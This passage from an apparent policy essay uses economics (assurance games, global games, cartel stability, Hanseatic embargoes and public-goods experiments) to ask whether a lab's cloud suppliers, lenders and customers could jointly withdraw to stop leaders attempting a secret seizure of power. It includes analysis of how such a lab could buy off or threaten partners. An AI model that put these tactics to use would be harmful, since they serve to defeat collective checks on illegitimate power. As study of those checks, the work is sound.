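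If no supplier has spare capacity, B is zero. Fewer exits may also be enough to stop the lab, because nobody can replace the capacity it loses. Suppose it takes two exits instead of three. A pessimistic supplier that gives each rival a one-in-ten chance of leaving would then put its own chance of being pivotal at 24%, up from 3%. That is enough for Microsoft to leave. Once Microsoft has left publicly, one more exit will stop the lab. If the other three suppliers are still as pessimistic about one another, each will think it 81% likely that its own exit would be pivotal, which is well above any of their break-even chances. Each would prefer that one of the others left, which could cause delay, but Microsoft, which had the least to lose, has made it much easier for a second supplier to leave.

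Finally, suppose the harm would cost Google its entire value, say $3 trillion. With backfilling and three exits needed, its break-even chance falls from 57% to about 2%. Google would then leave if it thought each rival had at least an 8% chance of leaving. Below that, it would stay even though its survival was at stake, because its exit would almost certainly make no difference.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

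The same inequality shows when the suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is no penalty for staying, and the harm to each supplier is greater than G but less than G + B. All four would be better off if they all left, since each would give up G to avoid a larger harm. But each does better by staying, even when its own exit would stop the lab, because it would keep its contract and gain the others' business. In the example, all four suppliers face this dilemma if the harm to each is $38 billion. Without backfilling, the dilemma would not arise, because a supplier that knew it was pivotal would leave.

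If the harm is greater than G + B and the lab fails only when all four suppliers leave, they are in an assurance game. If the harm were $100 billion, Google would leave only if it thought each rival was at least about 83% likely to leave.

If three of the four suppliers must leave to stop the lab, the stable outcomes are that nobody leaves or that three leave and one stays. Each supplier would like to be the one that stays, so suppliers have more room to free ride when a lab is easier to stop. If the company then carries on under new leaders, the supplier that stayed keeps its contract and perhaps wins more. If the company collapses, that contract is worth little, and even a small penalty for having stayed would make leaving the better choice.

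### Why lenders might run when suppliers would stay

When one supplier leaves, compute becomes scarcer for the lab and the remaining suppliers can charge more. A lender's exit, however, can make staying less attractive to the other lenders. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why with a model of a bank that has put its depositors' money into long-term investments.

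In a version with round numbers, a hundred people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's investments will pay $1.50 per dollar next year, but only $1 if it has to end them now. Anyone who withdraws now gets $1.10, first come, first served. If 25 people need their money early, the bank ends $27.50 of investments to pay them, and the other 75 get $1.45 each next year, which is more than they would have got by withdrawing. If 80 people withdraw, the bank has to end $88 of investments, and the remaining 20 get only 90 cents each. After 90 withdrawals, the bank has only $1 left.

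A depositor should therefore wait if he expects the others to wait, and withdraw if he expects a run. Both outcomes are stable, and a run can begin at a healthy bank. Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything could start one if it changes what depositors expect of one another.

A lab that relies on short-term loans or regular new funding is exposed in a similar way. If one lender refuses to renew, the lab is more likely to run out of money, which gives the other lenders more reason to refuse as well. This can happen even if nobody organises them and none of them wants to punish the lab. But a run could also ruin a lab whose leaders had done nothing wrong, or leave a guilty lab with plenty of cash unharmed.

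Anthropic has about $249 billion after its listing, so a run is little threat to it in the near term. But some of its funding links one partner's decision to another's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although Google has since paid part of its money. If so many customers left that Anthropic missed a target, Google could withhold the rest without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

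A lender that has already paid out, however, cannot ask for its money back before it is due. The 9% interest on Broadcom's notes adds to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Broadcom would then have a strong reason to keep Anthropic solvent, whoever was running it.

Diamond and Dybvig analyse two traditional defences against bank runs. A bank can suspend withdrawals once they pass a certain level, or the government can insure deposits so that nobody gains by withdrawing first. A rogue lab could copy the first with long-term loans and the second with a government guarantee of its debts. The guarantee is more worrying, because lab leaders with allies in government might well obtain one.

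### How small doubts can settle the outcome

An assurance game has two stable outcomes, and the theory so far does not show which will happen. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found that a little private uncertainty about the facts can leave only one stable outcome. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result with an example about two investors, which applies equally to two suppliers that must both leave to stop a lab.

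Suppose each of two suppliers gets a payoff of 0 if it stays. A supplier that leaves gets θ if the other also leaves and θ − 1 if the other stays, where θ (theta) measures the strength of the case for leaving. If both know θ exactly, both leave when it is above 1 and both stay when it is below 0, whatever they expect of each other. When θ is between 0 and 1, they might both leave or both stay.

Now suppose each supplier sees θ with a small private error, as two companies might when their investigators read slightly different evidence. A supplier whose reading is 0 thinks there is a one-half chance that the other's reading is below 0, in which case the other will certainly stay. Its expected payoff from leaving is therefore at most −½, so it stays, and so does a supplier with a reading slightly above 0. Knowing this, a supplier with a slightly higher reading also stays. Repeating the argument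 pushes the boundary up to ½, and the same argument starting from high readings brings it down to ½. However small the errors are, each supplier leaves if its reading is above ½ and stays if it is below.

In effect, each supplier leaves only if leaving would be its better choice assuming the other is equally likely to leave or stay. Game theorists call the choice that passes this test risk-dominant. With no penalty for staying, the harm in the earlier inequality must be more than twice G + B for a supplier to leave. Two suppliers with Google's figures would leave only if they expected harm of more than $114 billion. At $100 billion both would stay, although leaving together would make each $43 billion better off.

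Morris and Shin find that, in a game with many players, each should act as if any share of the others, from none to all, were equally likely to join. If four suppliers must all leave, this suggests that each should assume a one-in-four chance that the other three will go. A supplier with Google's figures would then need to expect harm of about $228 billion before leaving. The more suppliers that must leave together, the more harm each must expect before it leaves.

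This result requires at least a remote chance of facts so bad that a supplier would leave whatever the other did, and of facts good enough that it would stay regardless. It also assumes that each exit makes others more willing to leave, which is untrue when a supplier that leaves is easy to replace. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to any number of players and actions, but found that the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors in players' information.

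Public information can undo the result. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* points out that market prices combine what individuals know privately and make it public, so more than one outcome may become possible again. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. If the price fell suddenly, each supplier would learn something about the accusation and would know that the other suppliers had seen the same fall. Morris and Shin use this kind of shared knowledge to explain why markets can react strongly when a central banker merely repeats a known policy. For the same reason, a court ruling or an official finding might influence a lab's partners more than better evidence that each had obtained privately.

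### Why a few suppliers can act more easily than many customers

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that small groups further their common interests more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of the benefit, so one member may find it worthwhile to provide the whole benefit alone. Members also notice when someone fails to contribute, and they need less effort to reach an agreement. Olson quotes David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot.

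Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even if it bore the whole burden of achieving the group's goal. A lab's suppliers are a privileged group if one of them is indispensable and would lose more from the lab's success than from withdrawing. Otherwise they are an "intermediate" group, in which members notice what the others do but none can profitably act alone. Such a group may succeed, but only with some coordination. Customers form a "latent" group, so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson expected latent groups to fail unless somebody forced their members to contribute or rewarded them separately for doing so.

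He also found that, in small groups, the member with the most at stake tends to do more than its share while smaller members wait. If one hyperscaler had far more to fear from a rogue lab than the others, it might have to leave first and get little help.

However, Olson distinguished groups that welcome new members, such as campaigners for a tax cut, from firms that compete for a fixed amount of business. When firms agree to restrict output, a single firm outside the agreement can take all the sales they give up. A rogue lab's suppliers resemble both groups, because they all benefit if the lab fails but compete for its contracts. Olson adds that an agreement can survive a holdout whose costs rise steeply as it expands. Suppliers' costs rise this way when compute is scarce, which is another reason to expect joint withdrawal to work better then than in a glut.

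Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenge the claim about size. They agree that each person tends to contribute less in a larger group, but in their model the total is still greater whenever the cost of extra effort rises steeply enough. Suppose a customer's cost of using a lab less is the square of the percentage it cuts. One customer that halves its use bears a cost of 2,500. Ten customers of the same size that each cut 5% remove the same amount of business at a cost of 25 each, or 250 in total.

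This gives customers a better chance than Olson allowed, at least where they pay by usage and can cut back gradually. It helps less when a business has to rewrite its software before it can move any work, because most of the cost then comes at the first step.

### How a lab could buy off its partners

The analysis so far has treated the lab as passive, but its leaders would try to keep their partners and could offer some of them better terms than others. The closest theory concerns monopolists that ask customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from a rival. Chicago school economists argued that such contracts could not be profitable, because customers would demand more for signing than the monopoly was worth. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed how they could be.

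In their example, there are 100 customers and a new seller needs 15 of them to be viable, so the monopolist needs only 86 signatures to keep it out. A customer that expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, so it loses nothing by signing and will do so for almost no payment. If nobody signs, the rival enters and all the customers are better off. Both outcomes are stable, and the monopolist tries to bring about the first.

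The monopolist can do better still by approaching customers one at a time. Suppose it needs 90 signatures, each customer loses 14 by signing, and the monopolist earns 10 from each of the 100 customers. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But once it has paid 70 customers, it would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures, because it would then earn 300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 can see that if one of them refused, the monopolist would just pay someone else, so they sign for nothing. Working backwards, Rasmusen and colleagues show that the monopolist need not pay even the first 70.

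A rogue lab could use the same method. Suppose it has three suppliers and needs two of them. Each earns $30 billion from its contract and would suffer $100 billion of harm if the lab's leaders succeeded. A supplier that knew it was pivotal would want at least $70 billion on top of its profit to stay. The lab approaches the suppliers in turn, and each makes a public and binding decision. What happens depends on how much the lab's leaders are willing to pay to survive:

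- **Less than $70 billion.** The lab cannot afford even one pivotal supplier, so it fails.
- **Between $70 billion and $140 billion.** It pays the first supplier $70 billion. The second knows that, if it refuses, the lab will pay the third. It therefore stays for its ordinary profit, and so does the third.
- **More than $140 billion.** The first supplier knows that, if it refuses, the lab can buy both of the others. It stays for its ordinary profit, as do the rest, and the lab pays nothing extra.

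So a rich enough lab may not need to bribe anyone, because its ability to do so already makes each supplier's refusal pointless. The last of these cases requires much less than the $249 billion that Anthropic held after its listing.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected part of the original analysis and showed that a seller who can treat customers differently can pay some of them enough to sign regardless of what the rest do, leaving the others with no reason to hold out. The strategy then depends less on customers failing to coordinate. *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, which tested the theory on human subjects, notes that customers are in something like an assurance game when the seller cannot treat them differently. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted the correction in their reply (2000) but stressed that this kind of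 exclusion is normally unprofitable and works only under limited conditions.

Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely where customers can easily talk to one another, and the few large suppliers of a lab certainly could. The lab might respond with offers that expire within a day, before its suppliers have time to confer. Talking would also help less against a lab that could pay for the signatures it needed, since each supplier would still be tempted to take the money. To resist, the suppliers would first have to make a binding agreement with one another.

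The three-supplier example assumes that the lab has the bargaining power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. When compute is scarce, a pivotal supplier could instead demand most of what survival is worth to the lab. This would make loyalty more expensive to buy, but it would also give suppliers a reason to become pivotal and sell their support.

### Whether a partner would trade its survival for profit

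One objection to this argument is that no sane company would help someone seize absolute power for a cloud contract, since profits are worth little to a company that the new rulers can confiscate. This is right for a supplier that knows it is pivotal, because no plausible profit comes close to $3 trillion.

But most suppliers would not know that. They would be choosing between a certain profit and a small chance of preventing a disaster, and the example with total harm shows that this chance can be too small to justify leaving. Doubt about the accusation makes the chance smaller still. A supplier that thinks the accusation is only 10% likely to be true should count $3 trillion of harm as $300 billion. With Google's figures, it would then need a 19% chance of being pivotal to justify leaving, instead of 2%.

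The lab's leaders could also promise to protect partners that stayed and threaten to ruin those that left. Suppose Google would lose all $3 trillion if it left and the lab still won, but only $2 trillion if it stayed and the lab won. It would then leave only if it thought each rival was at least 44% likely to leave, compared with 8% when the lab treated everyone alike. Google might reasonably doubt the promise, but it would find the threat easier to believe.

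Such a threat has little force until the lab looks likely to win. Partners that fear for their survival may then want above all to be on the winning side, like soldiers in a coup. Partners that expect greater harm have a stronger reason to leave early, but if they wait, the same fear could keep them with the lab.

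## Repeated dealings: cartels, merchant guilds and lenders

Two shops that would both like to close on Sundays will open anyway if they think only about this Sunday. But they face the same choice every week, and each can decide to close for as long as the other does. A shop that opens this week then gains one day's trade and loses all its later Sundays off. Cloud providers also deal with each other repeatedly, as rivals and sometimes as customers, so the prospect of losing future cooperation might hold them to an agreement to withdraw from a rogue lab.

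Most of the evidence on agreements between rivals comes from cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or share out a market.

### When a cartel can last

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn a yearly profit of Π, or Π/n each. Any one firm could cut its price slightly, take the whole market and earn almost Π for a year. The others would then stop cooperating, and competition would reduce everyone's profit to zero from the next year on.

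Whether a firm gives in to this temptation depends on its discount factor, δ (delta), which is the value it places today on a dollar it will receive in a year. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π ÷ [n(1 − δ)]

and cheating is worth Π. The firm does at least as well by keeping the agreement if Π ÷ [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, explain that the condition gets harder to meet as more firms join, because each firm's share of the cartel's profit shrinks while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market.

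| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor | Highest yearly interest rate at which the cartel can last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 14% |

At ordinary interest rates, even eight firms meet the condition, but that only means the agreement can last. If each firm expects the others to cheat, it will cheat too, and repeated dealings don't prevent this.

### Large orders and hidden cheating

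Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner pointed out in 1986 that cartels may be harder to sustain in good times than in bad. A member that cheats during a boom gains more sales immediately, while the future profits it risks stay the same. The cartel may therefore have to lower its price to keep members from cheating. Levenstein and Suslow add that the result can reverse if one good year tends to follow another, because a boom then also raises the future profits that a cheating member would lose.

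A very large order tempts cartel members to cheat, just as a boom does. With four firms and a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that cheats loses future profits worth 2.25 times the cartel's normal yearly profit. Taking the whole order instead of sharing it gains the firm three quarters of the order's profit, so it will cheat if the order is more than three times the cartel's normal yearly sales. Compute contracts can easily be that large. At the same discount factor, a ten-year contract for the whole market is worth about six and a half years of sales, and a supplier could sign it before its rivals reacted. A shortage of machines reduces the temptation.

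Cheating is also more attractive when rivals are slow to notice it. In the four-firm example, the cartel could survive if rivals took two years to notice, but not three. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would undermine most cartels. When a firm's sales fall, it often cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or customers are buying less.

Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how a cartel could cope with this uncertainty. Its members start a price war whenever the market price falls below a certain level, even if they believe nobody has cheated. If they accepted weak demand as an excuse, every member could cheat and blame demand. The price wars therefore help sustain the agreement.

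Companies boycotting a lab would face the same uncertainty. If the lab's models were still running two months after its suppliers left, the lab might be using its own chips, or one of the suppliers might be renting it machines through a leasing company. But the boycotters could not use Green and Porter's remedy, in which cartel members punish suspected cheating by going back to competing. If boycotters went back to competing for the lab's business, they would rescue it.

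### How long cartels last and what ends them

Cartels often last for years, although many are illegal. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, group averages ranged from 3.7 years for international cartels that broke up before the Second World War to 10 years for Japanese export cartels backed by their government. Within most groups, some cartels collapsed in about a year while others lasted more than a decade. Connor (2011) gives a median duration of 57 months and a mean of 82.

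*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven, and just under a tenth lasted two years or less. This sample probably makes cartels look more durable than they are, because an attempt that fails within weeks seldom attracts a prosecutor. That bias matters here because a joint withdrawal from a rogue lab would have to work at the first attempt.

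Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, in some cases after a member had confessed in return for leniency. Levenstein and Suslow argue that confessing was often a business decision. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel had little effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a more successful two-member cartel that controlled the entire world market for another chemical.

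About one cartel in six broke up before the authorities intervened. Cheating was the main cause in six cases, and those cartels had lasted an average of 7.7 years. Others lost their market to outsiders. For example, Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up soon afterwards. Levenstein and Suslow's earlier survey likewise found that new competitors and quarrels over terms ended more cartels than cheating did.

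If boycotts are similar, the companies that sign a pledge to leave a rogue lab may threaten the boycott less than those that never signed. A young data-centre company or a foreign cloud provider could undermine the boycott by supplying the lab, as the Chinese vitamin makers undermined the cartel by selling outside it. The present shortage of compute makes this harder, because the newcomer would need machines to supply.

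### How cartel members police one another

Four fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Members of one cartonboard cartel sent their figures to Fides, a Zurich company, which returned the totals. Four fifths also divided up territories or customers, which made cheating easier to detect. Hoffmann-La Roche could monitor Takeda, the only member making vitamin B2 in Japan, by reading Japan's export statistics. Members met face to face in all 81 cartels.

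A third of the cartels had a rule for compensating members. A firm that had sold more than its share by the end of the year might have to buy from firms that had sold less. Cartels with such a rule were significantly less likely to break up on their own. Only 19% of the cartels punished a member, and those cartels were more likely to break up. The punishments may not have caused the break-ups, since they often followed deeper disagreements about prices or shares.

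Contrary to the formula, Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members, 7.4 on average, made no difference to how long a cartel lasted. One likely reason is that many of the larger cartels had a trade association to help run them.

These international cartels were more likely to break up if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Market interest rates made no difference to them, but Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* found that high real rates made break-ups more likely among more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013. Both findings suggest that firms in urgent need of money are unreliable cartel members. Among a lab's suppliers, that description best fits companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres for it.

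Rivals can act together for years, even at the risk of prison. But the firms that managed it had usually developed ways to share information and settle disputes, and a lab's partners would have to create these before they needed them. They could copy the compensation rule. If customers moved from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini during a boycott, Google would gain business while Amazon lost it, and Google could promise beforehand to share the gain. Competitors would have to consider antitrust law before making such a promise.

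### Why an embargo needed a guild

Medieval merchants had a problem closer to that of a lab's partners. They traded in foreign cities whose rulers could rob them or leave them unprotected, and their main defence was to stop coming. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that once trade had grown, such a boycott worked only if a guild could force its members to take part. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif 2006) gives a version of their model.

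In the model, a city taxes foreign merchants and pays for their protection, so it can save money by leaving a few of them unprotected. Those merchants can refuse to return, but a busy city loses almost nothing without them because its total trade hardly changes. The loss is still small if each victim's friends stay away too. The merchants can deter the city only by threatening to leave together.

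An example with invented figures shows why a guild that only announces an embargo may not be enough. Suppose x merchants do trade worth x × (200 − x) a year, which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The city collects 10% of the trade's value in tax and spends 4% of that value on protection. It values income received next year at 80% of the same income received now, so a steady income starting next year is worth four times its yearly amount.

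The city would save 400 by protecting nobody for a year. If every merchant then stayed away for good, it would lose 600 a year, a loss worth 2,400 today, so the threat of a complete embargo would deter it.

However, the fewer merchants there are, the more each one is worth to the city. A merchant who breaks the embargo can therefore expect good treatment, and perhaps unusually good terms. In this example, as many as 90 merchants could keep trading during the embargo, each relying only on his own threat to leave. The city's trade would fall by just 1%, costing it 24 in present value, far less than the 400 it saved by cheating. So the threat of an embargo will not deter the city if merchants are free to ignore it.

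Greif argues that guilds could punish their own members. A guild often had exclusive trading rights in its home town, and a merchant who lost his membership lost his share of them. In 1240, Flemish merchants agreed that anyone who ignored a ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the rest.

### The embargoes of Bruges

Bruges, in Flanders, was one of northern Europe's main trading cities. In 1280, after repeated mistreatment, the German merchants there moved their business to Aardenburg, along with most of the other foreign traders. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later, and the traders came back. According to Greif, the city then kept its promises to the other foreigners but not to the Germans. The Germans' trading office in Bruges could give orders only to merchants already in the city, so it could not stop other Germans from arriving to trade during an embargo.

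The German towns began to discipline one another in 1284, which Greif regards as a milestone. They stopped sending grain to Norway after an attack on a German ship, and when Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of their trading offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans imposed another embargo on Bruges, this time without the other foreign merchants, and the city respected the resulting agreement for decades.

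The best-known embargo, against Flanders, began in 1358. By then the towns had formed the Hansa, or Hanseatic League, which threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Grain became scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemish had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*.

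Greif's account fits these events well, but von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, point out that the Hansa hardly ever carried out its threat. Bremen was the only town it expelled for refusing to join an embargo, and Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the league for 74 years. When the Hansa imposed another embargo on Flanders in 1388, the Prussian towns stayed out, won special concessions and went on trading there without being expelled. Kampen again ignored the embargo. In 1451, during another embargo, even Cologne openly sold wine to Flanders. Von der Fehr and Harbord conclude that towns joined embargoes when it suited them.

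They think demands for compensation kept merchants from breaking the embargoes. The Hansa would return only after Bruges had paid merchants for their losses, as it did in 1392 with 11,100 Flemish pounds. Bruges preferred having the whole league back to trading with a few embargo-breakers, so it had reason to cheat the embargo-breakers and settle with the league as soon as it could. Merchants who foresaw this had little to gain by breaking the embargo.

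With so few cases, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, as it may have with Cologne in 1358, but Bremen's success must have made expulsion less frightening. The embargoes show that a boycott can succeed without everyone taking part. Kampen traded with Bruges from 1358 to 1360 but evidently could not replace the grain that the Hansa withheld. A rogue lab could also keep a few small suppliers and still run short of compute.

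Bruges also stopped an embargo before it started. In 1377–78 its authorities learned that the German merchants had orders to leave, arrested them and confiscated their goods, and the trading office backed down. A cloud provider that gives a lab ninety days' notice takes a similar risk if the lab has allies in government who could seize the provider's data centres.

### What a lab's partners have in place of a guild

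Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't belong to any organization that could shut one of them out of its home market. A chipmaker such as Nvidia has power closer to a guild's, because it could refuse to sell new chips to a cloud provider that took over a rogue lab's business. But Nvidia would lose sales by refusing, and it owns shares in Anthropic. Governments have stronger ways to punish a provider that keeps serving the lab.

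The compensation idea may be easier to adapt. Suppliers that withdrew could promise to return as soon as the lab had removed its leaders. The lab's new managers would need these suppliers more than one that had stayed, and might try to get out of any special terms it had won from the old leaders. That prospect would make staying look less profitable, unless the supplier thought the old leaders would keep control.

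The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie rejects the claim that merchant guilds solved a general problem of trade. Von der Fehr and Harbord report that she sees the guilds as monopolies that enriched their members and the rulers at everyone else's expense. If she is right, the merchants of the Hansa were more like a cartel, enduring embargoes to protect their own profitable privileges, whereas a lab's partners would have no such privileges to win back.

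### Whether anyone lends to a defaulter

The question is slightly different for investors and lenders, and economists have studied it in countries that stop paying their debts. Foreign lenders cannot easily seize a country's property, so a country may repay mainly because it will want to borrow again. That reason is strong only if other lenders would also refuse to lend to a country that had defaulted.

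Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions creditors cannot rely on a small country's wish to protect its reputation to make it repay. They need sanctions they can impose directly. The basic reason is that the country can use savings instead of future loans. Suppose it borrowed $100 million after a bad harvest and owes $110 million after a good one. If it defaults and deposits the $110 million abroad, it can draw on that money after the next bad harvest, so it no longer needs its old lenders or any new ones.

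Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that nobody enforces any promises, so a defaulting country cannot count on a foreign bank to return its deposit. They found that lending can survive in these conditions, even with rival lenders ready to step in, because borrower and lender both expect to gain from continuing. The only punishments are changes to later payments, which the two sides would not agree to cancel when the time came.

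Anthropic has about $249 billion after its listing. These are the kind of savings Bulow and Rogoff had in mind, so a threat never to lend to it again would have little force. Under Kletzer and Wright's assumption, it matters where that money is held. A lab can use its cash only while banks will pay it out and suppliers will accept it, so in a crisis the banks holding Anthropic's deposits could matter more than its lenders.

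A lab without such savings would have to persuade new lenders that leaders who had just broken the law would repay them. Suppliers have less to fear, because they can demand payment each month in advance. A rogue lab might therefore fail to attract new lenders but still find new suppliers.

### Cartel members profit and boycotters pay

A company that cheats on a cartel gives up its share of the extra profit that members earn each year, whereas a company in a boycott loses money every year it takes part. The other members could threaten to end the boycott if one of them broke it, but this would deter only a company that feared the lab's success more than it wanted the lab's business. For any other company, the penalty has to come from outside the boycott, as it did for guild members, who could lose their trading rights at home.

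The earlier example with four suppliers shows roughly how large this penalty would have to be. In that example, Google made $57.1 billion by staying and backfilling after the others had left. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent yearly loss starting next year is worth nine times its annual amount, so Google's rivals would have to cost it about $6.3 billion a year to cancel the gain. To cancel only the $20.7 billion it made from backfilling, they would have to cost it $2.3 billion a year. Few dealings between cloud rivals are likely to bring in that much profit, and a company that withheld them would usually lose money too.

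### The last round

A threat of future punishment works only if there will be a chance to carry it out. If a cartel's members knew in advance which year would be their last, each would cheat in that year. Since they would all cheat then whatever had happened before, none would have a reason to keep to the agreement the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start.

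An uncertain ending does less damage. Each firm multiplies its discount factor by the chance that there will be another year. If firms would otherwise value next year's dollar at 95 cents, four of them can sustain a cartel as long as the chance of its ending in any year is below about 21%. For eight firms, the limit is about 8%. This may be why the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied were in danger when a member had financial trouble, since the other members can't punish a firm that is about to disappear.

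A successful seizure of power could be the last round for all the partners at once. The new rulers would control the courts and could protect a supplier that had stayed with them. Any penalty for staying would then apply only if the lab failed, so penalties would deter suppliers less as the lab's chance of winning rose. A supplier that gives the lab an even chance would count a $20.7 billion penalty as about $10.4 billion. Cancelling Google's $20.7 billion profit from backfilling would therefore take a threatened penalty of $41.4 billion, or $207 billion if Google thought the lab had a 90% chance.

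### An attempt in stages

One reply is that seizing a country is likely to take more than one step. The secret coup that Forethought describes spans several generations of AI models. The lab needs its partners throughout, so they have many chances to respond and to punish any partner that doesn't.

Suppose the partners could act every month and valued next month's dollar at 99 cents. If each month had a 10% chance of being the last in which punishment was possible, their effective discount factor would be 0.89, just enough to sustain collusion among eight equal firms in the cartel model. If the chance were 50%, it would be 0.495, slightly too low even for two firms. Cooperation among the partners therefore depends on how likely they think it is that the next step will be the last they can punish.

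Withdrawing in stages would also let partners test one another before they gave up whole contracts. They could start by refusing the lab any new capacity until it admitted outside inspectors. This would expose any supplier that broke the agreement and give those that kept it more reason to trust each other later.

But the lab chooses the stages, so it can keep each early step too small to be worth a boycott, hide the steps that would alarm people, and move quickly at the end. Levenstein and Suslow say that cartels often tolerate a little cheating because a price war would cost more. Partners might tolerate a lab's small offences for the same reason, even though each offence could leave the lab less dependent on them.

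Repeated dealings would therefore help most against a slow, visible attempt to seize power, and only if the partners had agreed early on what they would do at each step. The German towns had nearly eighty years, from 1280 to 1358, to learn from one embargo of Bruges and organise the next. A lab's partners would probably have to learn from smaller disputes, before any lab had made such an attempt.

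## Laboratory experiments on joint punishment and coordination

Laboratory experiments, unlike the records of cartels and embargoes, let economists observe every attempt at joint action and change one thing at a time, such as the number of players or whether they may talk. But the players are mostly students, who earn perhaps $20 to $35 for an hour or two. They don't answer to a board or consult lawyers, and at worst they go home with less money. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes joint action easier or harder than of how often large companies would manage it.

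### Paying to punish free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project, which paid each group member 0.4 tokens for every token put in. If all four put in everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one student kept everything while the other three put in everything, that student earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

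In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, members contributed only 3.2 tokens on average by the last round, and more than half contributed nothing. The same groups also played ten rounds in which members could see each other's contributions and pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points cost more. In the last of these rounds, the average contribution was 18.2 tokens, and 82.5% of students contributed everything.

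Students punished even when they had nothing to gain by it. In some sessions Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher would almost never knowingly benefit from a target's better behaviour later. Contributions still averaged 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without. Nobody learned who had punished whom, so each student could also have left the punishing to the other two. Many punished anyway, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to anger at free riders.

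Cooperation did not break down as the last round approached, although the standard theory of repeated games predicts that it should. But the students could always punish after the final contributions, and a lab's partners might not get that chance if its leaders had already won.

Punishment was also cheap. A student gained 12 tokens by keeping everything, and the other three could together take away 13.2 by spending one token each. At that rate, the other suppliers in the earlier four-supplier example could spend about $13 billion in total to cancel the $57.1 billion that Google makes by staying and backfilling. It would probably cost real cloud providers far more, because their main way to hurt a rival is to refuse business that is profitable for both sides.

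In an experiment published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied how many of a target's tokens a player could destroy by spending one token on punishment. Cooperation was nearly complete when one token destroyed several. When it destroyed too few, cooperation decayed, and the players ended up poorer than if they had been unable to punish.

### When one holdout can spoil the result

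Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and is paid according to that number and the lowest number picked in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns $1.30, and nobody can earn more by picking a lower number. A player who picks 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, while a player who picks 7 earns 10 cents if someone else picks 1.

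In coordination experiments surveyed by Devetag and Ortmann (2006) in *When and Why?*, groups of 14 to 16 people soon sank to the worst of seven stable outcomes. People who kept the same partner in two-person games reached the best outcome, but those who changed partners every round did not.

Group size matters so much because a player who picks 7 needs everyone else to pick 7 too. Suppose that each of the other players picks either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then earns more on average only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will pick 7. In a pair, the player needs to think the partner is 50% likely to pick 7. In a group of four, each of the others has to be about 79% likely to do so, and in a group of 15, about 95%.

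If a lab could survive on any one of its suppliers, the suppliers would be playing something like this game, with the added temptation to backfill for those that withdrew. Three or four suppliers would have a much better chance of withdrawing together than 15. For customers, the game understates the effect of partial withdrawal, because a lab that loses half of them is worse off even if the other half stay.

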